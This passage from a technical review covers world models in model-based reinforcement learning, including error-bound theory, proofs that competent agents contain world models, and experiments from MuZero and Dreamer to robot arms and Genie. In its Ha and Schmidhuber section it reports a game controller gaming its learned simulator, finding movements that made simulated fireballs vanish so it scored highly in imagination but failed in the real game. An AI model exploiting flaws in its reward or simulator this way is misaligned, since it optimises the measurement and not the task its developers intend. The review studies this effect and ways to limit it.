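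Lobel and Parr also prove that nobody can improve on their bound without further assumptions. Their example has two states. The agent actually stays in the first state and earns 1 at every step, but its model predicts a chance $e$ at each step of falling into the second state, where it would earn nothing and never leave. A robot holding a glass would be in a similar position if its model wrongly predicted a one-in-a-hundred chance of dropping the glass at each step.

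Most environments tolerate some prediction error. A cup that lands two millimetres from its predicted position still stands on the shelf, and the next prediction may be just as accurate. To choose between two plans, a planner also needs only the difference between their predicted values, so an error that shifts both equally does not change its choice.

Counting each step as right or wrong makes little sense for positions and speeds, however. A model that is always off by a tenth of a millimetre is wrong at every step, so $e = 1$ and the bound is useless. The accumulated error depends instead on whether the environment magnifies small differences. Suppose the model adds a new error of 0.1 mm at each step, and the environment multiplies the existing error by 1.1, as might happen when a tall stack of cups starts to lean. After 50 steps the error is 116 mm. If the environment multiplies it by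 0.9 instead, as when a cup settles into a groove, the error never reaches 1 mm, even though the model's one-step accuracy is the same.

Jiang uses a related point to explain why world models have a bad reputation for compounding error in practice. The theory defines error as misplaced probability, but developers often train a network to output a single next state and minimise its squared distance from the real one. A small distance does not guarantee that little probability is misplaced. A predicted picture may differ from the true one in only a few pixels and yet show an arrangement the environment could never produce. The next forecast then starts from a state unlike anything in the training data. Minimising distance is justified if nearby states have similar values, which is plausible for a cup in the middle of a table but not for one at the edge.

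### Why a planner finds the model's mistakes

Prediction errors do more harm when a planner compares many plans and picks the one with the highest predicted reward than when the plan is fixed in advance. A plan can rank first because it is good or because the model overrates it, so the chosen plan is more likely to be overrated than a typical one. This selection effect, known as model exploitation, can occur even if the model is not too optimistic on average and the planner is not designed to search for the model's errors.

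Suppose a careful route is worth 30 and each of several risky routes is worth 20. The model rates the careful route and 95% of risky routes correctly, but it rates the other 5% at 40. If the mistakes are independent, the outcome depends on how many risky routes the planner considers.

| Risky routes considered | Chance that the model overrates at least one | Average reward the agent really gets |
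|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 27.7 |
| 20 | 64% | 23.6 |
| 100 | 99.4% | 20.1 |

More searching makes the agent do worse, even though the model is equally accurate in every row. In a real model, the errors are rarely independent, because similar plans tend to share them. This does little to reduce the problem when the planner resamples around its best candidates, because it will concentrate on the region that the model overrates. Experiments with learned models show the same effect.

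Lobel and Parr split the loss from planning with an imperfect model in a way that shows where selection enters. Write $V$ for a plan's true value, $\hat V$ for the model's estimate, $\pi^*$ for the truly best plan and $\hat\pi$ for the plan that the planner picks. Then

$$V(\pi^*) - V(\hat\pi) = \big[V(\pi^*) - \hat V(\pi^*)\big] + \big[\hat V(\pi^*) - \hat V(\hat\pi)\big] + \big[\hat V(\hat\pi) - V(\hat\pi)\big].$$

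The first bracket is how much the model underrates the best plan, and the last is how much it overrates the chosen one. The middle bracket is never positive, because the planner picks whatever the model rates highest. In the example, the three brackets are 0, −10 and 20, so the agent loses 10.

The loss is therefore at most twice the error in evaluating a single plan, or 25.5 out of 50 for the model with $e = 0.01$. This bound holds only if the error rate stays below 1% on every plan the planner might choose. An average error rate below 1% on recorded plans is not enough, because the chosen plan is not typical.

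### Short rollouts, ensembles and replanning

The most direct remedy is to keep rollouts short. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, proposed starting many short rollouts from states the agent has actually visited and training a policy on the results. By the bound above, a five-step rollout with $e = 0.01$ has an error of at most 0.15. Ten such rollouts contain as many imagined steps as one 50-step rollout, but their combined error is at most 1.5 instead of 12.75. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the quadratic growth of the error as the reason such methods use fewer than about ten steps.

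Janner and colleagues found their worst-case analysis too pessimistic to be of much use because, taken literally, it implied that real data is always preferable to imagined data. They could justify using the model only after adding a measured estimate of how well it generalises to new behaviour. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training with this method often uses about 5 to 20 imagined steps for every real one, and the real steps help limit the effect of the model's bias. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) refines the approach by estimating where the model is reliable and adjusting the length of each rollout accordingly.

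A rollout as short as five steps may end before the agent gets round the box. The agent then needs another way to estimate how good the final state is, and that estimate can also be wrong.

Another remedy is an ensemble, a group of models that developers train separately so that they make different mistakes. The planner scores each plan by the average prediction minus a penalty for disagreement. Suppose a careful route scores 30, and four models out of five overrate a risky route at 40 while the fifth correctly rates it at 20. The risky route's average is 36, which would beat the careful route. But the standard deviation is 8, so a penalty of one standard deviation lowers the score to 28, and the planner chooses the careful route. If all five models overrate the risky route at 40, there is no disagreement and no penalty, which is a real danger when they have all learned from the same recordings.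 The penalty also lowers the scores of good but unfamiliar plans, so the agent may become too cautious to discover them.

Frequent replanning also keeps prediction errors from accumulating. If the agent takes a new picture after each push, a model that underestimates every push by two millimetres is never more than two millimetres off, however many pushes the plan contains. Replanning corrects the agent's estimate of the current state but leaves the model unchanged, so the planner may keep choosing a route that the model overrates. It also comes too late if the first action breaks the cup.

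### Being right about what matters

A model can make large errors without any effect on a plan's value. Jiang gives an exact form of the simulation lemma in which the error in the value of a policy $\pi$ is the size of

$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{s'} \big(\hat P(s' \mid s,a) - P(s' \mid s,a)\big)\, \hat V^{\pi}(s')\Big].$$

Here $P$ is the true probability of each next state $s'$, and $\hat P$ is the model's. The average covers the states and actions that actually occur under the policy. The formula weights the error in each state's probability by that state's value. Suppose a cup may come to rest at the left or the right of a shelf. If both places are worth 10, the model can swap their probabilities without changing the expected value. If the left is worth 10 and the right only 2, moving a probability of 0.1 from one side to the other changes the expected value by 0.8.

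Under value equivalence, two models are equally good for a given goal if they lead to the same values, however much they differ otherwise. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a maze. The value of a square depends only on its distance from the exit, so a model can confuse two equally distant squares without affecting any decision. Value equivalence is why a system such as MuZero can plan well without predicting images. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) likewise notes that a world model need not capture every aspect of the environment. Which details a model can leave out depends on the goal. If the exit moves, the two squares may no longer be equally far from it, and confusing them could affect decisions.

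Lower prediction error can give worse control, a problem called objective mismatch. Suppose one model's prediction of a cup's position is off by 20 mm in the 1% of states where the cup is next to the box, and by 1 mm in all others. Its average error is 1.19 mm. A second model is off by 3 mm everywhere. The first model scores better on a prediction test, but if the arm has to clear the box by 10 mm, only the second is safe to use.

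More data will not always solve this. Jiang proves that, in environments with randomness, a wrong model can score better than the true one even with unlimited data, if developers train it to predict the rewards that follow a recorded sequence of actions. Suppose the cup is equally likely to land with its handle on the left or the right. Gripping the handle's side earns a reward of 1, and gripping the other side earns 0. In the recordings, the robot grips at random.

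The true model samples the handle's side at random, so its predicted reward is wrong half the time and its average squared error is 0.5. A wrong model predicts that the cup always lands with its handle to the front, where either grip earns 0.5. Its prediction is always off by 0.5, so its average squared error is 0.25. But a robot that looks before it grips can earn 1 every time, and the wrong model predicts only 0.5 for that policy. Training to minimise this error would therefore favour a model in which looking first has no benefit.

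Jiang shows that, even without randomness, this way of training can need an enormous amount of data because it compares whole sequences of actions. Two choices at each of 20 steps produce more than a million sequences.

### What a competent agent must have learned

Value equivalence suggests that an agent with one goal needs very little knowledge of its environment. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) shows that in an environment with $n$ states and $m$ actions, learning which policy is optimal for one task reveals $n \log m$ bits about the environment. For 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits, whereas a full description may need as many as 1,900 separate probabilities.

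In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that any agent competent at a broad enough range of goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. They point out that Conant and Ashby's 1970 "good regulator" theorem, which sounds similar, establishes only that the controller's policy is deterministic, and such a policy could take the same action in every state.

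The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions, in which the agent sees the full state and the transition probabilities never change. The agent must be able to get from any state to any other. A goal of depth $n$ is a sequence of up to $n$ sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. The agent's policy is deterministic, and for every goal up to depth $n$, its chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best achievable. With $\delta = 0.1$, an agent must succeed at least 72% of the time where the best possible agent would succeed 80%.

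Anyone who can query such an agent can then estimate every transition probability $P$ with an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For $P = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most 0.24 at depth 11, 0.075 at depth 101 and 0.024 at depth 1,001.

In the proof, a tester offers the agent a choice of two bets. Suppose the tester wants to know how often a smooth cup slips from a gentle grip. The agent can meet its goal either by pressing a left-hand button and then making 100 lifts with at most $k$ slips, or by pressing a right-hand button and then making 100 lifts with more than $k$ slips. The buttons have no effect on the lifts. A competent agent presses the right-hand button when $k$ is small and the left-hand button when $k$ is large. If it switches at about $k = 30$, the cup slips about 30% of the time. The tester needs to see only the first press, not the agent's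 internal workings.

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of this procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At every depth, their agent failed completely at some goals, so it did not meet the theorem's conditions. The average error in the recovered model still fell at about the predicted rate as the agent learned to handle deeper goals.

The result shows that the policy contains enough information to reconstruct the transition probabilities. It does not show that the agent plans with this information, or that it has a separate component that an engineer could inspect or replace. The result also does not apply to agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of even a perfect agent of this kind contains no useful information about any single transition probability.

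The theorem's guarantee is also weak for rare events. For an event with probability 0.01, the error at depth 101 can be 0.015, so the agent may act as if the event never happens. The theorem also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which excludes environments with irreversible accidents, such as breaking a cup. Rare events and irreversible accidents are probably what a safety engineer would most want the model to include.

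The theorem also guarantees something closer to a predictor than to a simulator. For a step with two equally likely outcomes, the model recovered at depth 101 may misplace 0.075 of the probability. With $e = 0.075$, the bound $te$ passes 1 after 14 steps. The recovered model may well do better than this bound, but the theorem does not guarantee rollouts long enough to meet the first of the three conditions for level 2.

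### Extensions and objections from 2026

In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) question whether real agents can satisfy the theorem's main condition. They consider deterministic agents whose choices depend only on the goal and the current state. They prove that unless such an agent is perfect, no failure rate $\delta$ below 1 holds for goals of every depth. For example, if an agent is 99% as likely as the best possible agent to achieve a sub-goal, it is less than 1% as likely to achieve a goal that repeats the sub-goal 500 times. Richens and colleagues argue that even an agent with a high failure rate must have a very accurate model if it handles deep enough goals. Lu and colleagues' result suggests that few agents will handle goals that deep.

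Their alternative is a guarantee for one transition at a time. They argue that agents know their environments in pieces, and that success on a website often depends on a single step such as logging in. If an agent does well on goals that test a particular transition, the error for that transition is at most

$$\frac{1}{2(n+1)(1-2\delta)} + \frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}\,P(1-P).$$

For $P = 0.5$, $\delta = 0.1$ and depth 101, this is 0.037, half the earlier figure. At depth 1,001 it is 0.032, which is worse than the original theorem's 0.024, so the improvement holds only for shallower goals. The algorithm in Lu and colleagues' main text also takes the true probability as an input, so it can check whether an agent understands a known environment but cannot discover the rules of an unknown one.

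*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to policies that include random choices and to environments with hidden states, if $\delta$ is below one half. It also shows that goals with only two alternatives are enough for deterministic agents.

Cifuentes acknowledges that, in the extension to hidden states, the goals refer to the hidden states themselves, so an agent can achieve one without any sign that it has. If the goals refer only to what the agent can observe, the result no longer holds. In the extreme case where every state looks the same, an agent can be optimal without knowing anything about the underlying environment. This seems a serious restriction, since people normally give robots goals that somebody can check by looking.

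Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, avoids the problem by asking only what an agent must predict about its future observations. For example, to bet well on which of two identical-looking cups will slip, an agent must remember how each behaved when the gripper last touched it. Nayebi also requires the agent to do well only on average, whereas Richens and colleagues require it to do well on every goal.

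Simple bets do not reveal how strongly the agent expects an outcome, because the agent will bet on a slip whether the probability is 0.6 or 0.9. Nayebi shows that a tester can recover the probability by offering the same bet against lotteries with different known odds. But no theorem of this kind can guarantee that an agent learns distinctions that its goals never test. A tester also cannot recover counterfactuals in Pearl's sense, such as whether a firmer grip would have held a cup that slipped, even from an agent that performs perfectly on all the test goals.

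*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) also concerns memory, in a setting where the agent is not told which environment it is in. In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) prove a version for agents that follow instructions in ordinary language. These agents must have a partial model of the states and actions relevant to what users want done. This version may be the most realistic for language-based agents, but its conclusion is correspondingly weaker.

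Letcher and colleagues study how many goals are needed to remove the ambiguity in value equivalence. Their agents store Q-values, which estimate the total future reward from each action in each state. In the maze, two squares may be equally far from one exit but not from a second, so each new goal rules out some wrong models. If the outcomes of actions are not random, one goal is enough as long as it gives every state a different value. If they are random, the guarantee requires at least as many goals as there are states.

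In practice, fewer goals can be enough to recover a model. Letcher and colleagues recovered nearly perfect models of a small four-room maze from agents trained on one goal when the outcomes of moves were certain, four when wind disturbed the moves, and 20 when the agent could be teleported. They also trained an agent to move a simulated two-jointed arm to four target positions, and extracted a model from its Q-values. New policies trained entirely inside that model were close to optimal at reaching particular speeds, although the original agent had only been given position goals.

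## Experiments with agents that learn or plan inside simulated games and robot scenes

The mathematical results show how much an agent can lose at a given model error rate. In an experiment, developers build the model, let an agent plan or train in it, and count how often the agent succeeds in the real game or on the real robot. Much of the early work used video games, where trials are easy to run and scores are exact.

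### A policy that exploited its own simulation

Ha and Schmidhuber's 2018 agent had three parts. One network compressed each picture from the game into a short list of numbers. A recurrent network used that list and the agent's action to predict a probability distribution over the next list. The third part, the controller, chose the action. In a car-racing game, the controller had only 867 parameters, while the other two parts together had several million. The two large networks learned from 10,000 episodes of random play.

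In the racing game, the controller trained on the game's actual tracks and used the recurrent network only for information about what was likely to come next. It scored 906 on average, just above the 900 that counts as solving the game. A controller that received only the compressed current picture averaged 632, or 788 with an extra layer. So the predictive network helped even though the agent never used it to simulate a sequence of future steps.

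The second game was a stricter test because the controller trained entirely inside the model, which also predicted whether the agent had died. In this game, monsters at the far end of a room throw fireballs, and the score is the number of time steps the agent survives, up to 2,100. In early runs, the controller found a way of moving that kept the simulated monsters from firing. If a fireball began to form, certain movements made it fade. The trick did not work in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber noted that the controller could read the model's internal state, which probably made such tricks easier to find.

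The remedy was to make the simulation more random by raising its temperature, a setting that controls how often the model generates something other than the most likely future.

| Temperature in training | Average score in the simulation | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

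At the lowest temperature, the simulated monsters hardly ever fired, so the controller learned nothing about dodging and did slightly worse than random play, which scores 210. Higher temperatures added randomness, which made flaws in the simulation harder to exploit and made the simulation harder than the real game. Too much randomness made it harder for the controller to learn. Ha and Schmidhuber could identify the best temperature only by testing controllers in the real game, and even at that temperature individual scores varied widely.

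### Search without pictures

MuZero instead plans with a model that never has to reproduce what the agent sees. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2020), in *Mastering Atari, Go, chess and shogi by planning with a learned model*, trained three networks together. The first turns the current board or screen into a latent state. The second takes a latent state and a move, and outputs the next latent state and the reward. The third estimates how good a latent state is and which moves look promising in it. During training, the system follows real games for five steps at a time and corrects all three networks wherever their predicted rewards, values or moves are wrong.

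Before each move, MuZero builds a tree of possible continuations and searches mostly the promising branches. It runs 800 simulations per move in the board games and 50 in Atari video games. MuZero is given the legal moves for the current position but not for positions further down the tree. It could therefore search illegal moves there, but it learns to give them very little probability because they never occur in its training games.

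AlphaZero, DeepMind's earlier system, searches with the true rules of the game. MuZero matched it at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. MuZero also set a new record across 57 Atari games, where nobody had written out the rules for a planner to use.

Another experiment varied how long MuZero could search before each move. In Go, it trained with about a tenth of a second per move and kept improving when it had up to ten seconds, almost as if it were searching with the real rules, so the learned model was evidently good enough for searches much larger than those in training. In Atari, more search helped much less, and MuZero played well even when it took the move its policy suggested without any real search. Search had presumably helped mainly during training, by giving the policy better moves to copy. An agent can therefore rely much more on a world model while it is learning than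 it does afterwards.

### DreamerV3 step by step

Dreamer is a series of agents that use a world model mainly for practice. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) described the third version in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, published in *Nature*. Its latent state has two parts:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, o_t), \qquad \hat z_t \sim p(\hat z_t \mid h_t).$$

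The recurrent part, $h_t$, carries information forward from earlier steps. The second part, $z_t$, adds information from the new observation $o_t$. The model also predicts $z_t$ without using the observation, which gives $\hat z_t$. Training makes $\hat z_t$ and $z_t$ more similar to each other, and requires the latent state to contain enough information to reconstruct the picture and predict the reward and whether the episode continues.

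Once the model can predict $z_t$, it can run without the game. Dreamer starts from a situation in its stored experience. The policy chooses an action, the model computes the next latent state using its predicted $z_t$, and the process repeats for 15 steps. A separate network, the critic, estimates the total reward that would follow. Dreamer then adjusts the policy to favour actions that led to higher totals. The agent also keeps playing the real game, and the model trains on the new experience.

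Short rollouts limit compounding error, but they make the agent rely heavily on the critic to estimate later rewards. Dreamer discounts rewards by a factor of 0.997 per step, so for a steady stream of rewards, the first 15 steps account for only about 4% of the discounted total. The critic estimates the rest, and it also learns largely from imagined steps.

The main claim for DreamerV3 is that it works on very different tasks without adjustment. Hafner and colleagues used the same settings on more than 150 tasks, from robot control to Atari, and it generally did better than specialised methods. Because one game may give rewards of 0.1 and another 10,000, the networks predict a compressed version of large numbers, and the system rescales total rewards to a standard range before updating the policy. It doesn't magnify very small totals, because they might be noise. On a set of 3D navigation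 and puzzle tasks, DreamerV3 outperformed strong agents that had ten times as much experience.

Minecraft was the most demanding test. To obtain a diamond, a player has to collect wood, make tools, find iron, smelt it and dig deep, usually in a new landscape each time. The agent received a reward for each of 12 milestones but no human examples. Within 100 million steps, or about 58 days of play at normal speed, every DreamerV3 agent found at least one diamond, while none of the comparison agents did. However, Hafner and colleagues simplified the controls so that blocks broke faster than normal and crafting an item took a single action.

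They also tested which training signals mattered, and performance fell much further when the latent state stopped learning from image reconstruction than when it stopped learning from rewards and values. MuZero learns without reconstructing images, but rewards in Atari are frequent and MuZero played up to 20 billion frames. Reconstruction probably matters most when rewards are rare, because the model can still learn from every image. The drawback is that the model also learns details that don't affect any decision. *Learning Task-Sufficient World Models by Synergizing Agentic Exploration and Structured Modeling* describes an approach in between, in which the agent deliberately probes its environment to expose the hidden factors that affect control, and the model keeps only those. The resulting policies needed less experience and carried over to some unseen tasks.

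### Learning from recordings alone

DreamerV3 could correct its model by playing. Its successor, Dreamer 4, learned from about 2,500 hours of recorded human Minecraft play and never interacted with the game during training (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025, *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*). This setting is closer to robotics, where practice in the real world is risky.

Training had three stages. The world model learned to generate the next frames of video from earlier frames and the player's mouse and keyboard actions. The policy then learned to imitate the recorded players, and another network learned to recognise when a milestone had been reached. Finally, the policy practised inside the world model by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for straying far from the recorded behaviour. The penalty matters because tricks like the vanishing fireballs are most likely to exist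 where there are few recordings, and the policy did not practise in the real game, which could have exposed them.

In the real game, Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe in 29% of hour-long episodes and found a diamond in 0.7%. The diamond rate is still far from reliable, but finding one takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, and no earlier agent had done it by learning only from recordings. Practice inside the model also produced better results than imitation with the same underlying network, which is good evidence that imagined experience helped the agent beyond what it learned by copying.

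Human players tried 16 short tasks inside the model's simulation of Minecraft, such as building a small wall, and completed 14, compared with five in the best earlier Minecraft model. The model also needed recorded actions for only a small part of the video. With 100 hours of labelled play, its predictions of the effects of actions reached about 85% of the picture accuracy it had when all the video was labelled. This is encouraging for robotics, because video is plentiful but few recordings include matching motor commands. However, the model's memory covered less than ten seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes changed for no reason.

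### A robot arm that plans towards a picture

V-JEPA 2, by Assran and colleagues, applies the same division of data to a real robot arm. The developers first trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video to predict the latent description of hidden portions of a clip, rather than their pixels. They then froze the encoder and trained a second network on less than 62 hours of robot recordings to predict how the latent state changes when the arm moves.

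The planner chooses movements that should bring the scene closer to a goal picture, as in the cup example at the start. Assran and colleagues tested it on robot arms in two laboratories that had contributed no training data. They compared it with Octo, a policy that maps pictures directly to movements and had learned from many more robot recordings.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 with planner | Octo |
|---|---|---|
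| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

Each figure comes from about 20 trials, so chance probably explains why the cup appeared easier to pick up and place than to grasp. The advantage over Octo is too large and consistent to be chance. But the two systems differ in almost every way, so the table cannot show how much of the gap comes from planning with a model and how much from the million hours of video.

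The pick-and-place results also depended on a person who, in effect, did the long-range planning. Besides the final goal picture, the person supplied pictures of the object in the gripper and of the object near its destination, and the planner worked towards each in turn.

### Plans at several timescales

A hierarchy of world models might supply those intermediate goals itself. Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026) built one, *H-JEPA*, at universities and AMI Labs, the company Yann LeCun co-founded in 2025. It stacks several predictors, each with its own latent space. In the simulated tasks, one step at the lowest level covers five time steps of the environment, and a step at each higher level covers twice as many as one at the level below.

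In the main test, a simulated four-legged robot has to walk to a given place in a maze, on average about 82 time steps away. The lowest level would need about 16 predictions in a row to get there, while the third level needs about four. The third level searches for coarse actions whose predicted end state is close to the goal, and the first state along that plan becomes the target for the level below. That level plans in finer steps and sets the next target, until the lowest level outputs commands for the legs. The robot replans after each short stretch.

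| Levels | Success on 50 maze tasks, average of three training runs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 18.0% |
| 2 | 39.3% |
| 3 | 73.3% |
| 4 | 63.3% |

The hierarchy divides the route into stages and also measures distance to the goal differently. Zhang and colleagues tested each change separately. A three-level planner with the same stages but a single latent space for all levels succeeded a little over half as often as the full three-level system. When the lowest level of the full system planned the whole route alone but measured distance in a higher level's latent space, the success rate was at most 22.0%, barely distinguishable from the single-level result. The two changes together therefore raised the success rate by much more than the sum of their separate gains.

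The lowest level's latent state describes every joint, so two states in neighbouring parts of the maze can be as far apart as two at opposite ends if the legs are in different positions. The planner then gets almost no sign of progress until it is near the goal. Leg positions are hard to predict 20 time steps ahead, so the third level largely drops them and keeps the robot's location. As a result, distances between its states rise smoothly along the corridors. This helps when the goal is a place, but if the goal were a particular pose, the third level would have lost information the planner needed.

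The benefit was smaller in two tasks that involved moving objects, where nothing in the scene changed much faster than the rest and the higher levels discarded little information. In one of these, pushing a T-shaped block, the three-level model did badly however much computing the planner used. Zhang and colleagues suspect that it had too little training data. Higher levels need longer clips, and the recordings of that task were short, so the three-level model had only 58% as many training examples as the single-level one. All of these tests used a fixed camera and background.

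Zhang and colleagues extended the method to DROID, a collection of real robot recordings in which the scene changes every time. At first it failed completely. The encoder kept the background, because that was easiest to predict, and discarded the robot. Adding inverse dynamics as a training signal fixed this, since the action is visible only in how the robot moved. They compared each planned path with the human operator's, without running the plans on a robot. A score of 0% equals not moving, and 100% is the operator's path. If the greatest distance from the operator's path is 30 cm for a stationary arm and 12 cm for the planned path, the plan scores 60%. Two levels scored higher than one and needed less computing. But a planned path close to the operator's can still miss the handle of a cup. Zhang and colleagues name control of a physical robot as the next step.

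Planning remains slow because H-JEPA starts with 25 to 800 candidate plans at every level and improves them over 30 to 90 rounds. *WARP-JEPA* (2026) replaces these rounds with a network that proposes plans in a single pass, then uses the world model to pick the best. The proposals stay close to recorded behaviour, which should also reduce model exploitation.

### Video models that control robots

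Other robot projects of 2026 started from video generators. Nvidia's DreamZero, a 14-billion-parameter network, generates the next stretch of video and the matching robot movements together. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on real robots with tasks and surroundings absent from DreamZero's training. It made more than twice as much progress as leading policies built on vision-language models. Adding 10 to 20 minutes of video of other robots or people doing the new tasks improved its results on those tasks by over 42%, even though the video included no motor commands.

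DreamZero generates one future and the movements that go with it, without comparing alternatives before acting. This makes it a policy that learned by predicting video. Its success suggests that learning to forecast helps a model learn to act. It does not show that the model can predict the effects of different actions, since a network can predict a successful grasp very well without being able to predict what a worse grasp would do.

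DreamDojo, also from Nvidia, does take the action as an input. Gao, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained it on 44,000 hours of first-person video of people handling objects. Such video contains no robot commands, so a separate network compressed the change between successive frames into a code that stood in for the action. They then adapted the model to a particular robot with a smaller set of recordings that included commands. A faster version runs at about 10 frames per second for over a minute, which lets a person steer a simulated robot live. Gao and colleagues also used it to choose between actions and to test policies.

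科技日报 reports that Nvidia presented its robot model GR00T 2 on November 9, 2026, and that Shengshu released another, Motubrain 2.0, on November 25. Shengshu says its model lets a robot watch a person do an unfamiliar task and attempt it without retraining. The newspaper also reports that the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence reviewed 102 public benchmarks and found that the field is fragmented and that some benchmark builders also compete on their own benchmarks. Success rates from different companies are therefore hard to compare, and the controlled experiments above are a better guide to what a world model contributes.

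### Playable video worlds

DeepMind's Genie models generate an environment as video, one frame at a time, in response to input from a person or an agent. The first Genie learned from 30,000 hours of internet videos of 2D platform games. The videos didn't record which buttons players had pressed, so the model inferred a small set of actions from how the picture changed. Google DeepMind (2024) introduced Genie 2 as a way to produce unlimited training environments. Genie 2 turned a single image into a 3D scene that responded to keyboard and mouse for up to a minute, and it could generate different futures from the same starting frame depending on the player's actions.

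Genie 3 was the first to run in real time, at a reported 24 frames per second in 720p (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025, *Genie 3*). For each new frame, the network refers to earlier frames instead of a stored map of the scene, so a tree can look the same after the player turns away and back. This memory covers about one minute, or 1,440 frames, and the scene stays largely consistent for a few minutes. Parker-Holder and Fruchter note that generating a world frame by frame is harder than generating a whole video at once, because inaccuracies accumulate.

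An agent in Genie 3 can mostly only move around. Larger changes, such as different weather or a new character, come from text instructions that someone types while the simulation runs. These widen the range of situations an agent can meet, but the agent doesn't necessarily cause them. This is a serious limit for robot training, where the consequences of handling objects matter most. Google DeepMind's *Create your own worlds* proposes using Genie 3 to train self-driving vehicles in complete safety, but it also says the model cannot reproduce real locations with perfect accuracy or reliably simulate several independent agents together. Both abilities seem important for simulating traffic.

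DeepMind tested SIMA, an agent that follows instructions in 3D games, in several scenes generated by Genie 3. SIMA received goals and sent its movements to Genie 3, which had no information about those goals. Parker-Holder and Fruchter present this as a check that the worlds are suitable for training, but give no success rates. When DeepMind announced SIMA 2 in November 2025, it reported that the new agent had also improved through its own practice in Genie worlds. This result does not establish how much such practice helps outside generated video.

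*Project Genie* (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026) opened a prototype based on Genie 3 to paying subscribers in the United States in January. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) announced the next version on October 27, with sound, more natural human movement and better physics. Subscribers got access from November 18, according to gen-ai.news' *Genie 4 is now available* (2026), which adds that DeepMind had not yet published the full technical improvements.

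Gangwar (2026), in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*, reports that Genie 4 keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, double the limit of Genie 3. This implies a one-minute limit for Genie 3, which matches how far back its memory reaches, but its developers described a "few minutes" of consistency. The two figures for Genie 3 probably measure different things, so it is unclear how much longer Genie 4's usable rollouts are.

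In Genie 4, a language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, also helps control the scene. It divides a typed request into smaller events and adjusts them, based on the video as it appears, to keep them on course. This is useful for storytelling but could confuse the results of an experiment with an agent. A door might open because the agent pushes it or because the request said it would. To measure the effect of the agent's actions, a developer would need to switch this guidance off or keep it identical across runs.

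### Separating the model from the planner

To show that a world model caused a gain, an experiment has to change the model and keep the planner the same. MuZero's comparison with the true rules of Go comes close. Assran and colleagues tried something similar on the robot arm, running the same kind of planner with Cosmos, a video-generating model from Nvidia. Picking up and placing a cup succeeded in 80% of trials with V-JEPA 2 and in none with Cosmos. But V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds per action with 800 candidates in each round, while Cosmos took four minutes with only 80. The difference in success therefore reflects both the quality and the speed of the predictions. Speed is a real advantage in a model that runs a robot, but it is little evidence of how well the model predicts what will happen to the cup.

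A model's value also depends on the planner that uses it. The lowest level of the three-level H-JEPA reached the goal in about a fifth of the maze tasks when it planned alone, and in almost three quarters when higher levels set its targets, although its own forecasts were the same in both cases. A success rate therefore applies only to the combination of model, planner and task tested, and a developer who changes any of them needs to measure it again.

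None of these experiments measured safety, and they ran too few trials to do so. If an arm succeeds in all of 20 trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level. Ruling out a failure rate above one in a thousand takes about 3,000 trials with no failures. The scores also ignore most kinds of harm. For example, the maze robot succeeds if it ends up near the goal, even if it hit something on the way.

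More trials would not solve the problem of distribution shift, because their results apply only to the conditions in which they took place. Assran and colleagues found that V-JEPA 2 was sensitive to camera position, and they tried several positions by hand until they found one that worked. If someone knocked the camera in a real kitchen, the robot arm would be working in conditions that none of the reported success rates cover.

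## Experiments with simulated websites, software and tools

Software is a convenient place to study world models because an engineer can check a prediction about a command by running it and comparing the actual output with the predicted one. Checking a prediction about a physical object, such as a cup, requires someone to move it. But the ease of running a command also raises the question of why anyone would predict what a program will do instead of running it.

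Researchers simulate websites and software partly because some actions on the real ones are hard to undo. *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the examples of submitting an order, creating an account and changing privacy settings on a single shopping site. Training an agent on real software can also be expensive because it can require thousands of separate working copies. Some systems, such as a company's private database, may have no copy to practise on.

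### Exact rules and hidden state

A program follows exact rules, but much of the state those rules act on is hidden from the agent, such as a failed payment recorded only in a server's database. *Web Agents with World Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2024) treats web navigation as a partially observable process because the agent has access only to the visible part of a page.

Suppose the program's output depends only on the hidden state $x$ and the action $a_t$, through a fixed function $g$. Even a world model that knows $g$ perfectly can then do no better than

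$$p(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t) = \sum_{x:\; g(x,a_t)=o_{t+1}} b_t(x),$$

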